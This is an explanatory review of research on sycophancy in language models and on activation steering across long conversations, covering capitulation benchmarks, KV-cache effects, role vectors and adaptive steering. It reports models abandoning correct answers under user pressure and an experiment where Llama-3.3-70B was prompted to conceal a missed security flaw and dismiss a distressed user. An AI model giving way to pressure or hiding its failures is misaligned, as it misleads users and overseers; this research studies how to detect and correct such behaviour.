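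Tang and colleagues also measured what makes the simulated user persuasive, using DeepSeek V4 Pro and the false premises. With SYCON-Bench's fixed script, 20% of conversations ended in collapse by turn 5. That rose to 33% when the simulated user could respond to each reply but had only the script's four strategies, and to 50% when it had all the tactics. A fixed script makes comparisons more repeatable, but it can substantially underestimate how often a model gives way to a persistent user.

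Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% to 26% for other types of message. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may explain part of this difference. As in SYCON-Bench, models often gave way despite having the correct information. In the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed.

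### Deference and capitulation

Developers build a chat model by training a base model to continue ordinary text, then fine-tuning it on example answers. They often finish with preference optimisation, which trains the model to give the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. Many researchers blame sycophancy on this last stage, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

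Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from five families of open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured deference by putting a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. To measure capitulation, they let the model answer first and then objected.

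The share of changed answers is a misleading measure of deference, because it also depends on how sure the model was. Let $a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the suggested one, with probabilities $p_0$ before the suggestion and $p$ after it. Yao and colleagues compute the lead of the model's own answer and the push from the suggestion:

$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead} - \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}$$

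The answer can change to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion divides the odds of the model's own answer against $x$ by ten. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and $x$ a probability of 0.1 starts with odds of 8 to 1 and ends at 0.8 to 1, so it changes its answer. A model with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 starts at 98 to 1 and ends at 9.8 to 1, so it keeps its answer, although the suggestion had the same influence on both models.

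Base models already defer to claims in the prompt, and they give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind on four datasets, and the base model and its finished version agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training, which is all the training after the base model, made the models much surer of their answers, so they often changed their answers less even when the push from a claim was no smaller. Part of that push comes from repeating an answer option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, but it had at least half the effect of a professor's opinion.

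By contrast, every post-trained checkpoint capitulated more than its base model did. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. They gave up at most 20% of them at nearly every level of certainty, and almost none of those they were most certain of. The finished models gave up between 6% and 52% of their most certain answers and, in most cases, over half of their least certain ones.

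The effect was stronger when the objection named another answer. Post-trained checkpoints adopted the answer suggested by "I think the answer is X" in 12% to 52% of cases when the suggestion came before the question, and in 61% to 100% when it came after their own answer. In most model families, certainty about an answer no longer made a change much less likely. The post-trained OLMo-2 checkpoints changed even the answers they were most certain of every time. Capitulation to this stronger objection also occurred without post-training, as the Llama-3.1 base model changed about half of its answers.

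In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found much more capitulation in base models than Yao and colleagues did. Three base models gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, more often than the versions fine-tuned on example answers. Both groups tested the same Llama-3.1 base model, so the difference probably comes from the tests. Yao and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter after one short objection. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used written answers, scored by a judge model, and a series of rebuttals that escalated to invented justifications and citations. Base models often produced malformed text in that test, which makes judging them harder.

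Both sets of results show sycophancy in models that had been fine-tuned but not preference-optimised. They disagree about how models behaved before fine-tuning. There is therefore good evidence that capitulation to plain objections begins in post-training, but much less that capitulation to persuasive objections does.

### Why a fix for deference may not stop capitulation

A control can reduce deference by weakening the influence of the user's claim or by making the model more confident in its answer. A test that counts changed answers on single prompts can't distinguish between the two. A control that only raises confidence may do well on that test and still fail in conversation, where several models abandoned even the answers they were most confident in.

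The direction of a steering vector could also be wrong for a conversation. Researchers often build sycophancy vectors from single prompts in which the user states an opinion, so the vector reflects how the model treats a claim in the prompt. Giving way to pushback may correspond to another direction, or to no single direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that worked against pushback in either model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) made Qwen3-30B give way 0.26 turns earlier on average on SYCON-Bench, but it used a vector built from the benchmark's own conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a vector built from single prompts would transfer.

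He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tested both formats on five open-weight models. Their score is the rate at which a model accepts an answer supported by a supplied text, minus the rate at which it follows unsupported claims. Without intervention, four of the five models scored lower when the claim or text arrived after the model's first answer. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 26.1 to 9.0. Their method, which reduces attention to the user's claim and increases attention to the evidence, improved the score in both formats, but they chose its settings separately for each. Testing transfer directly would mean keeping the settings that worked on single replies, as Herbster and colleagues did when they steered ten-turn conversations.

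### Do the single-answer tests measure steering well?

Even for a single answer, a test can overestimate the effect of steering if its format differs from ordinary use. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to its own programming. The steered model chose "Yes" when asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone and given two options. When the same question listed no options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without authorisation.

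They then used 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write continuations that either showed the intended behaviour or went against it. A good vector should make the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. Inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads, did both for truthfulness. Contrastive activation addition was less consistent. For example, its vector for short-sighted choices made both kinds less likely. This supports the claim that some earlier results were too optimistic, but the evidence is narrow because the main test covered one model and two steering methods. The test also measured the probability the model assigned to GPT-4's text instead of judging text that the model wrote itself.

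Yang and colleagues later got a more favourable result in their training study. They built sycophancy vectors from two-option questions and tested them on 20 open-ended prompts. In two of three models, pushing towards sycophancy raised a judge's rating by 20 to 27 points out of 100. Pushing away from it lowered the rating by only 5 to 11 points, and the smaller reductions could be due to chance.

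*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering survives conditions closer to deployment. Each method's strength is chosen in advance and kept the same for every test, as a developer would normally have to do. A method passes if it produces a large, stable change in the intended behaviour, lowers scores on general ability tests by no more than two percentage points, and keeps at least 80% of its score when the input changes. These changes include assigning the model a role, numbering the options instead of lettering them, and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

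Ding and colleagues report results on refusal for eight combinations of model and method. None passed all three tests, because all eight failed the first, some narrowly. On Llama-2-7B, for example, contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of the intended answer by 0.12, short of the 0.15 threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting results on separate data, so the number of failures depends partly on their judgment. Side effects differed by method, with contrastive activation addition staying within the permitted loss of ability on all four models and inference-time intervention exceeding it on all four.

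The results for changed inputs are harder to interpret. These are the average probabilities of the intended answer with contrastive activation addition, where guessing between two options would give 0.5:

| Model | No steering | Steered | Steered, question in Base64 | Share kept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | Fail |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | Fail |
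| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | Fail |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Pass |

All four models ended up scoring close to chance, so they may have been unable to read the encoded question. Gemma-7B passed because its steered score started low and had less room to fall. Assigning a role had mixed effects, and it raised Llama-2-13B's score from 0.75 to 0.86. Each question in the benchmark is also a separate multiple-choice item. The fixed strength resembles what happens in a conversation, but the test ends after one answer.

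### What a sound multi-turn test needs

An unsteered model has to go through the same conversations as the steered one, because behaviour drifts and text becomes more repetitive even without steering. A prompted model should too. When He and colleagues tested claims and evidence in a second turn, a system prompt that explained the difference between the two did better than two existing steering methods on all five models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the combined score was 39.0 with the prompt and 11.3 and 13.3 with the steering methods. Compared only with the baseline of 9.0, the steering methods would have looked like a small improvement. In a longer test, the prompted model should also get reminders.

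Behaviour and coherence need separate scores because an average can hide a trade-off between them. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, people rated the filtered vector above other methods for introducing the intended concept but lower for fluency and relevance. For sycophancy, the behaviour score must also include cases in which the user has good evidence. An input-filtering method tested by He and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5-9B's rate of following unsupported claims from 24.5% to 9.3%, but it also reduced the rate of accepting supported answers from 50.5% to 31.3%, so the model had become more resistant to users' claims in general.

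A judge can mistake repetition for resistance. In SPINE, the base version of Olmo 3 collapsed in only 8% of the stereotype conversations, largely because it kept repeating the same reply, which the judge counted as holding its position. Herbster and colleagues measure repetition as the share of sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn, and as the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared. Both tend to rise as the conversation gets longer, which is another reason to compare steered models with unsteered ones. Steering can increase repetition much more than conversation length does. In *Model vs. User* (2026), which steered models towards particular values, a repetition score for one Qwen model rose from 0.09 without steering to 0.74 in the worst case.

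Researchers also have to decide what to do with replies that reach the length limit. Xenos and colleagues capped replies at 300 tokens in their 20-turn test. Suppose 30 of 100 steered replies reach the limit, mostly because the model keeps repeating itself, but only 5 of 100 unsteered replies do. Discarding these replies removes the steered model's worst text and makes it look more coherent than it is. Keeping them can penalise a good reply that was merely cut off, and a judge may miss a concession that would have come in the last sentence. The unfinished text also stays in the conversation history and can affect later turns. In a fair test, researchers use the same generous limit for every method, report how many replies reached it, and decide how to score those replies before the first conversation starts.

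## What happens when a fixed vector stays on for many turns?

When a steering vector stays on at the same strength throughout a conversation, the conversation fills up with replies that the vector has already shaped. Experiments from 2026 found that the effect can build up until the text breaks down, and that the behaviour can also fade even though the vector is still on.

### How steering at one turn reaches the next

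The model's steered replies stay in its context. If a vector for islands makes the first reply compare a savings account to a harbour in Crete, the model is more likely to mention islands in the second turn even without the vector. Keeping the vector on makes this even more likely.

A very short intervention can work in a similar way within one reply. When Zhu and Zhu steered OLMo 3 7B at only the last token of a harmful request, the model wrote "Sorry" and then refused without further steering. Once a reply begins with an apology, a refusal is the most likely continuation.

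Steering can also carry over through the key-value cache. If steering changes an earlier token's activation from $h$ to $h+v$, an attention head in the next layer computes its value as follows, leaving out the rescaling:

$$W_V(h+v) = W_V h + W_V v$$

A later token that gives a share $s$ of its attention to steered tokens therefore receives an extra $s\,W_V v$, whatever words those tokens stand for. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) deliberately steers later tokens through the cache. It changes the keys and values stored at one token position, once, after the model has processed the prompt. The model then generates normally, and every new token attends to the altered entries.

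The cache route has limits that the text route doesn't. Attention shares add up to 1, so even a thousand steered tokens can't add more than $W_V v$ to one head's output. The effect also moves only upwards through the model, because a token's activation at one layer depends on earlier tokens' activations at lower layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so an effect that starts at layer 21 can pass from token to token through the cache at most 15 times before it reaches the output. The text route can repeat any number of times, because every word the model writes goes back in at the first layer.

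If the serving software keeps the cache from the steered replies, earlier steering affects later turns through both the cache and the text of those replies. If the software discards the cache and processes the history again without the vector, only the text carries over. Some developers also apply the vector to every token of the history, which steers the user's messages as well.

### A toy model of build-up

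A toy model shows how much depends on the share of the effect that carries over. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any data. Suppose that steering adds a push of 1 at every turn and that a fraction $r$ of the previous turn's total effect carries over. The effect at turn $t$ is then

$$x_t = 1 + r\,x_{t-1} = \frac{1-r^t}{1-r}$$

with $x_0 = 0$. If half the effect carries over, the total settles at 2. If nine tenths does, it heads for 10:

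| Turn | Half carries over | Nine tenths carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 8.78 |

Suppose also that replies stay fluent as long as the total is below 3. If half of the effect carries over each turn, the total never reaches 3. If nine tenths carries over, the total passes 3 at the fourth turn, and a test on single replies would not reveal the problem. To hold the effect at 1 in that case, the developer would have to cut the push to 0.1 after the first turn. Xenos and colleagues similarly suggest a strength that decays over time for conversations of more than 20 turns.

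*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* argues that repeated activation steering compounds across both layers and tokens, and calls the result "oversteering". The paper uses this argument to support its own method, which intervenes only once.

The toy model leaves out everything that counteracts the steering, such as unsteered text in the user's messages or a system prompt that specifies different behaviour. In a real conversation, the effect of steering can therefore also shrink from turn to turn.

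### Twenty turns with a topic vector

Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B to test contrastive covariance steering, which removes from a vector the directions that matter for other concepts. They used five concepts from AxBench: textures, drug regulation, negative reviews of artworks, mathematics, and islands and other places. Each conversation began with an ordinary request. The next 19 messages were the same for every subject and referred back to earlier replies, so the model had to use the history. They ran 30 conversations per method, and the software kept the steered cache throughout each one.

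They chose each method's settings using only the first reply. A judge model then rated later replies from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it got at least 1 on both. These are the percentages for the first three turns and the last three:

| Method | Has the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
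| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

(Linear-AcT adjusts each number in the activation separately, at several layers, instead of adding one vector.)

The prompt and the vectors failed in different ways. The prompted model stayed perfectly fluent but mentioned the concept less often. Contrastive activation addition kept the concept in about half of the replies, but the text fell into repetition loops. The filtered vector had a milder version of the same problem. It lost 15 points of fluency, though it expressed the concept slightly more often at the end than at the beginning. We would expect these problems if a vector's effect builds up over turns.

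The filtered vector finished ahead of the system prompt, 80% to 71%, but this lead is weak evidence. Each figure covers 90 replies, so the gap is about eight replies. Even if the replies were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, and replies from the same conversation are not independent. Xenos and colleagues also used only a single sentence as the prompt and never repeated it.

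The pass mark was low too. A score of 1 for the concept means it appears only minimally or awkwardly, and a score of 1 for fluency allows noticeable errors. The judge stopped rating relevance after the first turn, because later messages made sense only in context. A later reply about islands could therefore pass even if it had nothing to do with the user's message.

Herbster and colleagues found a similar but smaller decline in a larger model. They used a system prompt to instruct Llama-3.3-70B to behave badly, then tried to correct the behavior with a vector of fixed strength. In 20 conversations of five turns, the model had to hide a failure, such as a security flaw it had missed in a code review, when answering questions from a second copy of the model. In 40 conversations of ten turns, it had to be dismissive towards a user in distress.

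The fixed vector restored honesty and compassion in these conversations. Coherence held up over the five turns about honesty but declined over the ten turns about compassion. The tests differed in both length and subject, so they don't show which caused the decline. The fixed vector also produced more repetition than two methods that steer only tokens whose activations look misaligned.

The fixed vector's effect could build up only a little before it harmed the model's output. At high strengths, coherence fell sharply when the vector was applied just past the layer where it best restored compassion. Even at the settings Herbster and colleagues chose, the vector lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability.

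### Steering every token, or giving an instruction once

The steering in *DIAL* faded instead of building up. *DIAL* uses a small trained network, called an adapter, which reads a written instruction and computes a separate change for each token rather than using a fixed vector. The developer sets a fixed level, $\alpha$, and the language model's own weights don't change.

The adapter learns to imitate classifier-free guidance without running the model a second time for every token, so it keeps 96% to 99% of the model's normal speed in vLLM. Its target at $\alpha = 1$ is the same as prompting, and its target at $\alpha = 2$ exaggerates the prompt's effect as much as $\lambda = 1$ does in Dong and colleagues' formula.

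For each token, the adapter chooses a direction $u$ of length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, and moves the activation only if it falls short:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - u\cdot h)\,u$$

With $u$ = (1, 0) and a threshold of 2, the activation (0.5, 3) moves to (2, 3), while (2.5, 3) stays unchanged. The adapter can then shrink the result towards the activation's original length. On Gemma-2-9B it learned to restore that length almost completely, so the edit changes little besides the activation's direction.

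The multi-turn test used Gemma-2-9B and 100 concepts that the adapter had not seen in training. For each concept, ten ordinary requests formed one conversation, and every reply stayed in the context. The prompted model received the instruction once, in the first user message, while the adapter steered every token at $\alpha = 2$. A third method was a LoRA, trained to imitate the same guidance, which received the concept and level only at the start of its first reply. Two judge models scored how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2:

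| Turn | Adapter | Prompt given once | LoRA told once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.44 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Without steering, the score at turn 10 was 0.16, so the prompt had almost no effect by then. The adapter's effect lasted much longer but still weakened. Over turns 2 to 10, it scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests sent alone.

The prompt may have faded so quickly because it was in the first user message. An instruction there can reasonably be read as applying only to that message, and the model may have dropped it because the next request was about something else. Xenos and colleagues used the system prompt to ask for the concept "throughout your responses", and it still worked in 71% of replies at the end of 20 turns. The two tests used different models and scoring, but placement probably explains part of the contrast.

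A second version of the test supports this explanation. When every method received its instruction again at each turn, the prompt's concept score at turn 10 was 1.27, not far below its score at turn 1. Its overall score, which also counts relevance and fluency, was 1.34, much higher than the 0.75 that the adapter alone achieved when the instruction came once. Adding the adapter to the repeated prompt brought a further, smaller improvement and gave the best results, with 1.62 for the concept and 1.47 overall. This adapter alone therefore works much better than an instruction given once, but worse than one repeated at every turn.

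The adapter's own decline came largely from being trained only on single requests. *DIAL* describes a variant trained with one to four unrelated earlier turns in front of half the requests, which raised the training time from 4.1 to 12.0 hours of GPU time. Its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, about as high as with the repeated prompt. The same training didn't help the LoRA, which scored 0.12 at turn 10. The LoRA's instruction still appeared only once, at the top of the conversation, whereas the adapter receives the instruction separately and applies it to each token.

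A fixed vector doesn't depend on the context, so it can't fail on a long one in the way that the adapter not trained for length did. The decline in *DIAL* is therefore weak evidence that a fixed vector's effect would fade.

### A role as a vector: single answers

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested fixed vectors over 30 turns to see whether a vector can give a model an occupation, as a system prompt does, and whether the role then lasts longer. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law, an athlete and a cashier.

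To build the vectors, they had each role answer the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. They then subtracted the model's activations for the same questions under its default prompt. They gave more weight to answers that expressed the role more clearly, and weighted the two kinds of question equally in the final average. Because every role answered the same questions, the vector could not simply encode the subject of the questions.

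The vectors were very consistent across runs. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built each one 30 times, and the averages of two random halves of those runs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Even the lawyer and the law professor had clearly different vectors.

They then added the vectors to generated tokens only, and scaled each one to a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. An answer succeeded if a judge model rated it fully in role and coherent, and if it wasn't degenerate. These are the success rates for Qwen with a strength of 0.3 for the vector alone and 0.15 for the vector with a prompt:

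| Condition | Questions from the role's field | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 18.9% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Vector | 55.6% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Prompt | 80.0% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
| Prompt plus vector | 80.0% | 34.9% | 42.4% |

The overall rates are low because a cashier's answer to a legal question seldom shows the role clearly. The vector did about as well as the prompt on questions outside the role's field but much worse on questions inside it. This may be because the prompt describes how someone in that job reasons about the work, though Sampedro Mazon and colleagues didn't test this. That explanation would fit Bas and Novak's finding that steering can't supply knowledge.

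Adding a weak vector to the prompt gave the best result, but average coherence fell from 95.3 to 91.7 out of 100. A random vector of the same size as the role vector had no reliable effect, so the improvement did not come just from disturbing the model.

Much of each role's vector did little to produce that role. On Qwen, 36% to 76% of the vector's squared length lay along one direction shared by all six roles. That direction alone raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the vector raised it by 16.9 points. Steering too strongly degrades the text, so a developer who steers with the whole vector is probably using some of the available strength on a general shift that comes with adopting any role.

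On Llama, the vector alone raised success by only 7.0 points, leaving it 20 points behind the prompt. It worked only with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also tried 103 combinations of layer and strength on Llama, and none raised the average role score above the unsteered level, compared with 37 of 70 on Qwen. Yet Llama's vectors were nearly as consistent as Qwen's, so a cleanly measured direction may still be useless for steering.

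The problem may be how the vectors were built rather than Llama itself, since Bas and Novak successfully steered the same model towards personality traits. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built their vectors by contrasting a role with the default prompt, and they point out that other researchers contrast a trait with its opposite.

### Thirty turns in a role

For the long test, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran 18 conversations of 30 turns in each condition, three for each role. They lowered the strength of the vector alone to 0.25 on Qwen and 0.15 on Llama. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it expressed the role, and the researchers compared how fast the ratings fell.

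They also tested the cache route directly. In the ordinary steered condition, the model processed the history without the vector at every turn, so only the text carried over. In another condition, the software kept the cache from the steered replies. The average ratings at the beginning and end were:

| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
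| Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Vector, steered cache kept | 2.39 | 2.27 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| Prompt plus vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

The role faded in every condition. On Qwen, its rating fell a little more slowly with the vector than with the prompt, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). On Llama the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), but the steered role started out much weaker, so it had less room to fall. At the first turn, 11.1% of Llama's steered replies succeeded, compared with 44.4% of the prompted ones.

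On Qwen, combining the prompt and the vector had the strongest effect at first, but that effect also declined the fastest. By the last five turns, it matched the effect of the prompt alone. A developer who tested only the first few replies would have expected a lasting improvement. On Llama, the effect of the combination declined about as fast as that of the prompt alone.

One result suggests that a vector might last longer than a prompt. Over Qwen's last five turns, the vector's success rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than the prompt's (p = 0.044). Reply length could explain part of this lead, because replies that reached the 512-token limit counted as failures. Over the last ten turns, 35.0% of prompted replies reached the limit, compared with 8.9% of steered ones. The lead remained when Sampedro Mazon and colleagues excluded these replies. But they call it suggestive, and they chose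 the five-turn window after seeing the first results and didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

The ratings could also change only a little. Without any role, Qwen averaged about 2.1 on single questions, since an ordinary good answer usually gets a 2. The prompted role had therefore lost most of its visible effect by the end. As in the test by Xenos and colleagues, nobody repeated the prompt during the conversation.

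### Do repetition loops come from the cache?

Xenos and colleagues report that most of the older steering methods got worse when the software kept the steered cache. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found no reliable difference in the rate of decline between keeping the cache and processing the history again (p = 0.66 on Qwen and 0.33 on Llama). The results seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in ways that could explain it:

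| | Xenos and colleagues | *DIAL* | Sampedro Mazon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A topic unrelated to the request | A topic unrelated to the request | An occupation |
| Tokens steered | Each token during generation | All tokens, including the prompt | Generated tokens only |
| Strength | Chosen per concept, up to the activation's full length | Computed for each token | 0.25 or 0.15 of a typical activation's length |
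| Conversations per method | 30 of 20 turns | 100 of 10 turns | 18 of 30 turns |
| Main measure | Concept and fluency | Concept, relevance and fluency | Expression of the role |

Xenos and colleagues never ran their conversations without the steered cache, so they can't separate its effect from that of the text. A model that has repeated a sentence three times is likely to repeat it again, whatever is in the cache. Their decoding settings made this worse, because always taking the most probable token, with no penalty for repetition, makes it hard for a model to leave a loop. The runs with the filtered vector used the same kind of cache and the same settings, and 83% of their late replies were still fluent, so keeping the cache is not enough to cause a collapse.

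Steering strength is a more likely explanation. Xenos and colleagues chose whatever strength gave the best first reply, and contrastive activation addition already produced broken text in about a third of replies over the first three turns. In the toy model's terms, it started close to the limit, so even a small carry-over would push it past. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues set a minimum for average coherence when they chose their strengths, and they used lower strengths for long conversations than for single answers, so the same carry-over could go unnoticed.

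The effect may also depend on what the vector steers toward. To bring islands into answers about savings accounts, a vector has to push the model, at every turn, away from what it would otherwise write. A lawyer's manner fits most questions about law and many others, so a role vector can work without conflicting so directly with the request.

The cache comparison also measured how much the role declined, whereas the older vectors in the 20-turn test failed on fluency. Contrastive activation addition expressed its concept almost as often at the end as at the beginning, so a score for the concept alone would have shown no problem. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues counted incoherent and degenerate replies as failures, and their success rates show no drop comparable to the fall in fluent replies from 65% to 13%. Over Qwen's last five turns, the steered model was 7.8 points ahead of the prompted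 one with the kept cache and 13.3 points ahead without it. At moderate strengths, the cache doesn't seem to cause a collapse.

Eighteen conversations per condition are too few to rule out a smaller effect. On Qwen, the 95% interval for the difference in slope between the kept-cache condition and the prompt runs from about 0.09 points worse to 0.23 points better over the whole conversation. The prompted role lost only about 0.18 points in total. Comparing the two cache conditions directly is probably about as imprecise, so it could miss an effect as large as that loss.

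The share of replies that reached the length limit did differ noticeably on Qwen. Over the last ten turns, it was 23.3% with the kept cache and 8.9% without it. On Llama, it was 3.3% in both conditions. The difference on Qwen could be a mild form of the looping that Xenos and colleagues saw, or the replies may just have been longer, as they were with the prompt. To find out, researchers could run the vectors from the 20-turn test at several strengths, with and without the steered cache, and score repetition separately from the concept.

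## Do controls that adapt during a conversation work better?

A fixed steering vector has the same strength whether or not the reply already shows the intended behaviour. An adaptive control could steer less when the model shows that behaviour and more when it drifts away. In the most direct comparison, adaptive steering restored the intended behaviour about as well as fixed steering, or somewhat less well, and damaged the text less. However, most controls that researchers call dynamic respond to a single token or message and keep no record of the conversation.

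### What can a control respond to?

An adaptive control can vary whether it intervenes, how strongly, or in which direction. An earlier method called CAST varies only whether: it switches steering on if the input's activations resemble a chosen pattern. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, vary the strength for each token instead. At each layer, they train a classifier to distinguish the activations of unwanted text, such as toxic comments, from those of neutral text. Its output $g$, between 0 and 1, scales whatever steering method the developer has chosen. For a steering vector, this gives

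$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha\,v$$

The classifier's rating sets the strength of the push on each token, so a token rated 0.9 gets 90% of the full push and one rated 0.05 gets 5%. If steering at a lower layer has already moved a token away from toxicity, the classifier rates it lower and the next push is weaker. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that this gives a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving ability than constant steering or CAST.

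This method stores nothing between turns. It can still respond to the conversation indirectly, because a token's activation depends on all the earlier text. But it can't distinguish one odd word from a problem that has lasted for several sentences.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, tested whether a short memory helps. They compared several ways of choosing which tokens to steer, with the same vector, the same strength and the same share of steered tokens. A gate called CFP picks the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the target behaviour. Another, CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens fell short. If $e_t$ is the shortfall of token $t$ in standard deviations, then

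$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

where $p_t$, limited to between 0 and 1, is the probability of steering that token. Suppose that $\beta = 0.2$, $p_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa_p = 0.1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.4$. A token that falls short by 2 after a run of tokens on target has a 56% chance of being steered. If it is the fifth such token in a row, the chance is 94%. CFP would treat the two tokens alike.

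Because the running average gradually forgets, CLABS settles somewhat short of its target. Eshraghi and colleagues derive the size of this shortfall from a linear model of steering, in which a share $\phi$ of a token's alignment carries over to the next and steering a token adds $g$. The lasting shortfall is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\phi+g(\kappa_p+\kappa_i)}$$

With $\phi$ and $g$ both at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the memory term reduces the shortfall by 27%.

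In tests on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, choosing which tokens to steer mattered much more than keeping a memory of earlier ones. When only a few tokens could be steered, both gates changed the toxicity or emotion of the text two to three times as much as random selection did. In Gemma 2 2B, steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, and steering a random half raised it to 30.2. CFP raised it only to 24.5 and CLABS to 23.9. CLABS outperformed CFP most clearly when very few tokens could be steered. The memory in CLABS resets at the start of each reply.

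### Steering only the tokens that look misaligned

Herbster and colleagues compared fixed and selective steering in conversations. They had Llama-3.3-70B respond to 50 scenarios under good and malicious system prompts, then trained a linear classifier on the activations. The classifier gives a unit vector $\hat v$ and a boundary $m$. The projection of a token's activation $h$ onto this vector, $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$, indicates how honest or compassionate the token looks, and tokens with $\rho$ below $m$ count as misaligned.

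Their three methods change the projection and leave the rest of the activation alone:

- Fixed steering adds the same amount to every token: $\rho' = \rho + \alpha\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average projections of good and bad answers.
- Steering to a target projection moves every token below the boundary to one value: $\rho' = \mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+$, where $\sigma^+$ is the standard deviation among good answers.
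- Mirroring moves each token below the boundary by an amount that depends on its distance from it: $\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m-\rho)$.

Suppose the boundary is 1 and three tokens have projections of −2, 0.9 and 3:

| Method | Token at −2 | Token at 0.9 | Token at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push of 3 | 1 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Target projection of 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mirroring at strength 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 3 |

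The fixed push barely brings the misaligned token to the boundary but moves the aligned token far past its original position. Both selective methods leave the aligned token unchanged, but they treat the token at 0.9 very differently, and this difference matters for ordinary text.

Herbster and colleagues used much higher strengths than in this example. They mirrored at strength 4 for honesty, which would move the token at −2 to 22 instead of 4. Their target for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer, though these are standard deviations of averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. So although the selective methods steer fewer tokens, they can push those tokens very hard.

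On single answers under a malicious system prompt, selective steering did not restore the behaviour better than fixed steering. The table gives scores out of 100 for the behaviour and accuracy on the MMLU exam, where the fixed-steering figures are approximate:

| Method | Honesty | Compassion | MMLU, honesty vector | MMLU, compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 25 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
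| Fixed | 75 | 78 | 69% | 75% |
| Target projection | 77 | 75 | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirroring | 62 | 71 | 78.9% | 82.1% |

With a good system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. Mirroring preserved the model's general ability best but restored the least honesty. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, fixed steering scored 80 for honesty, compared with 66 for target projection and 54 for mirroring. The selective methods scored higher for compassion, with 77 and 78 compared with 71 for fixed steering.

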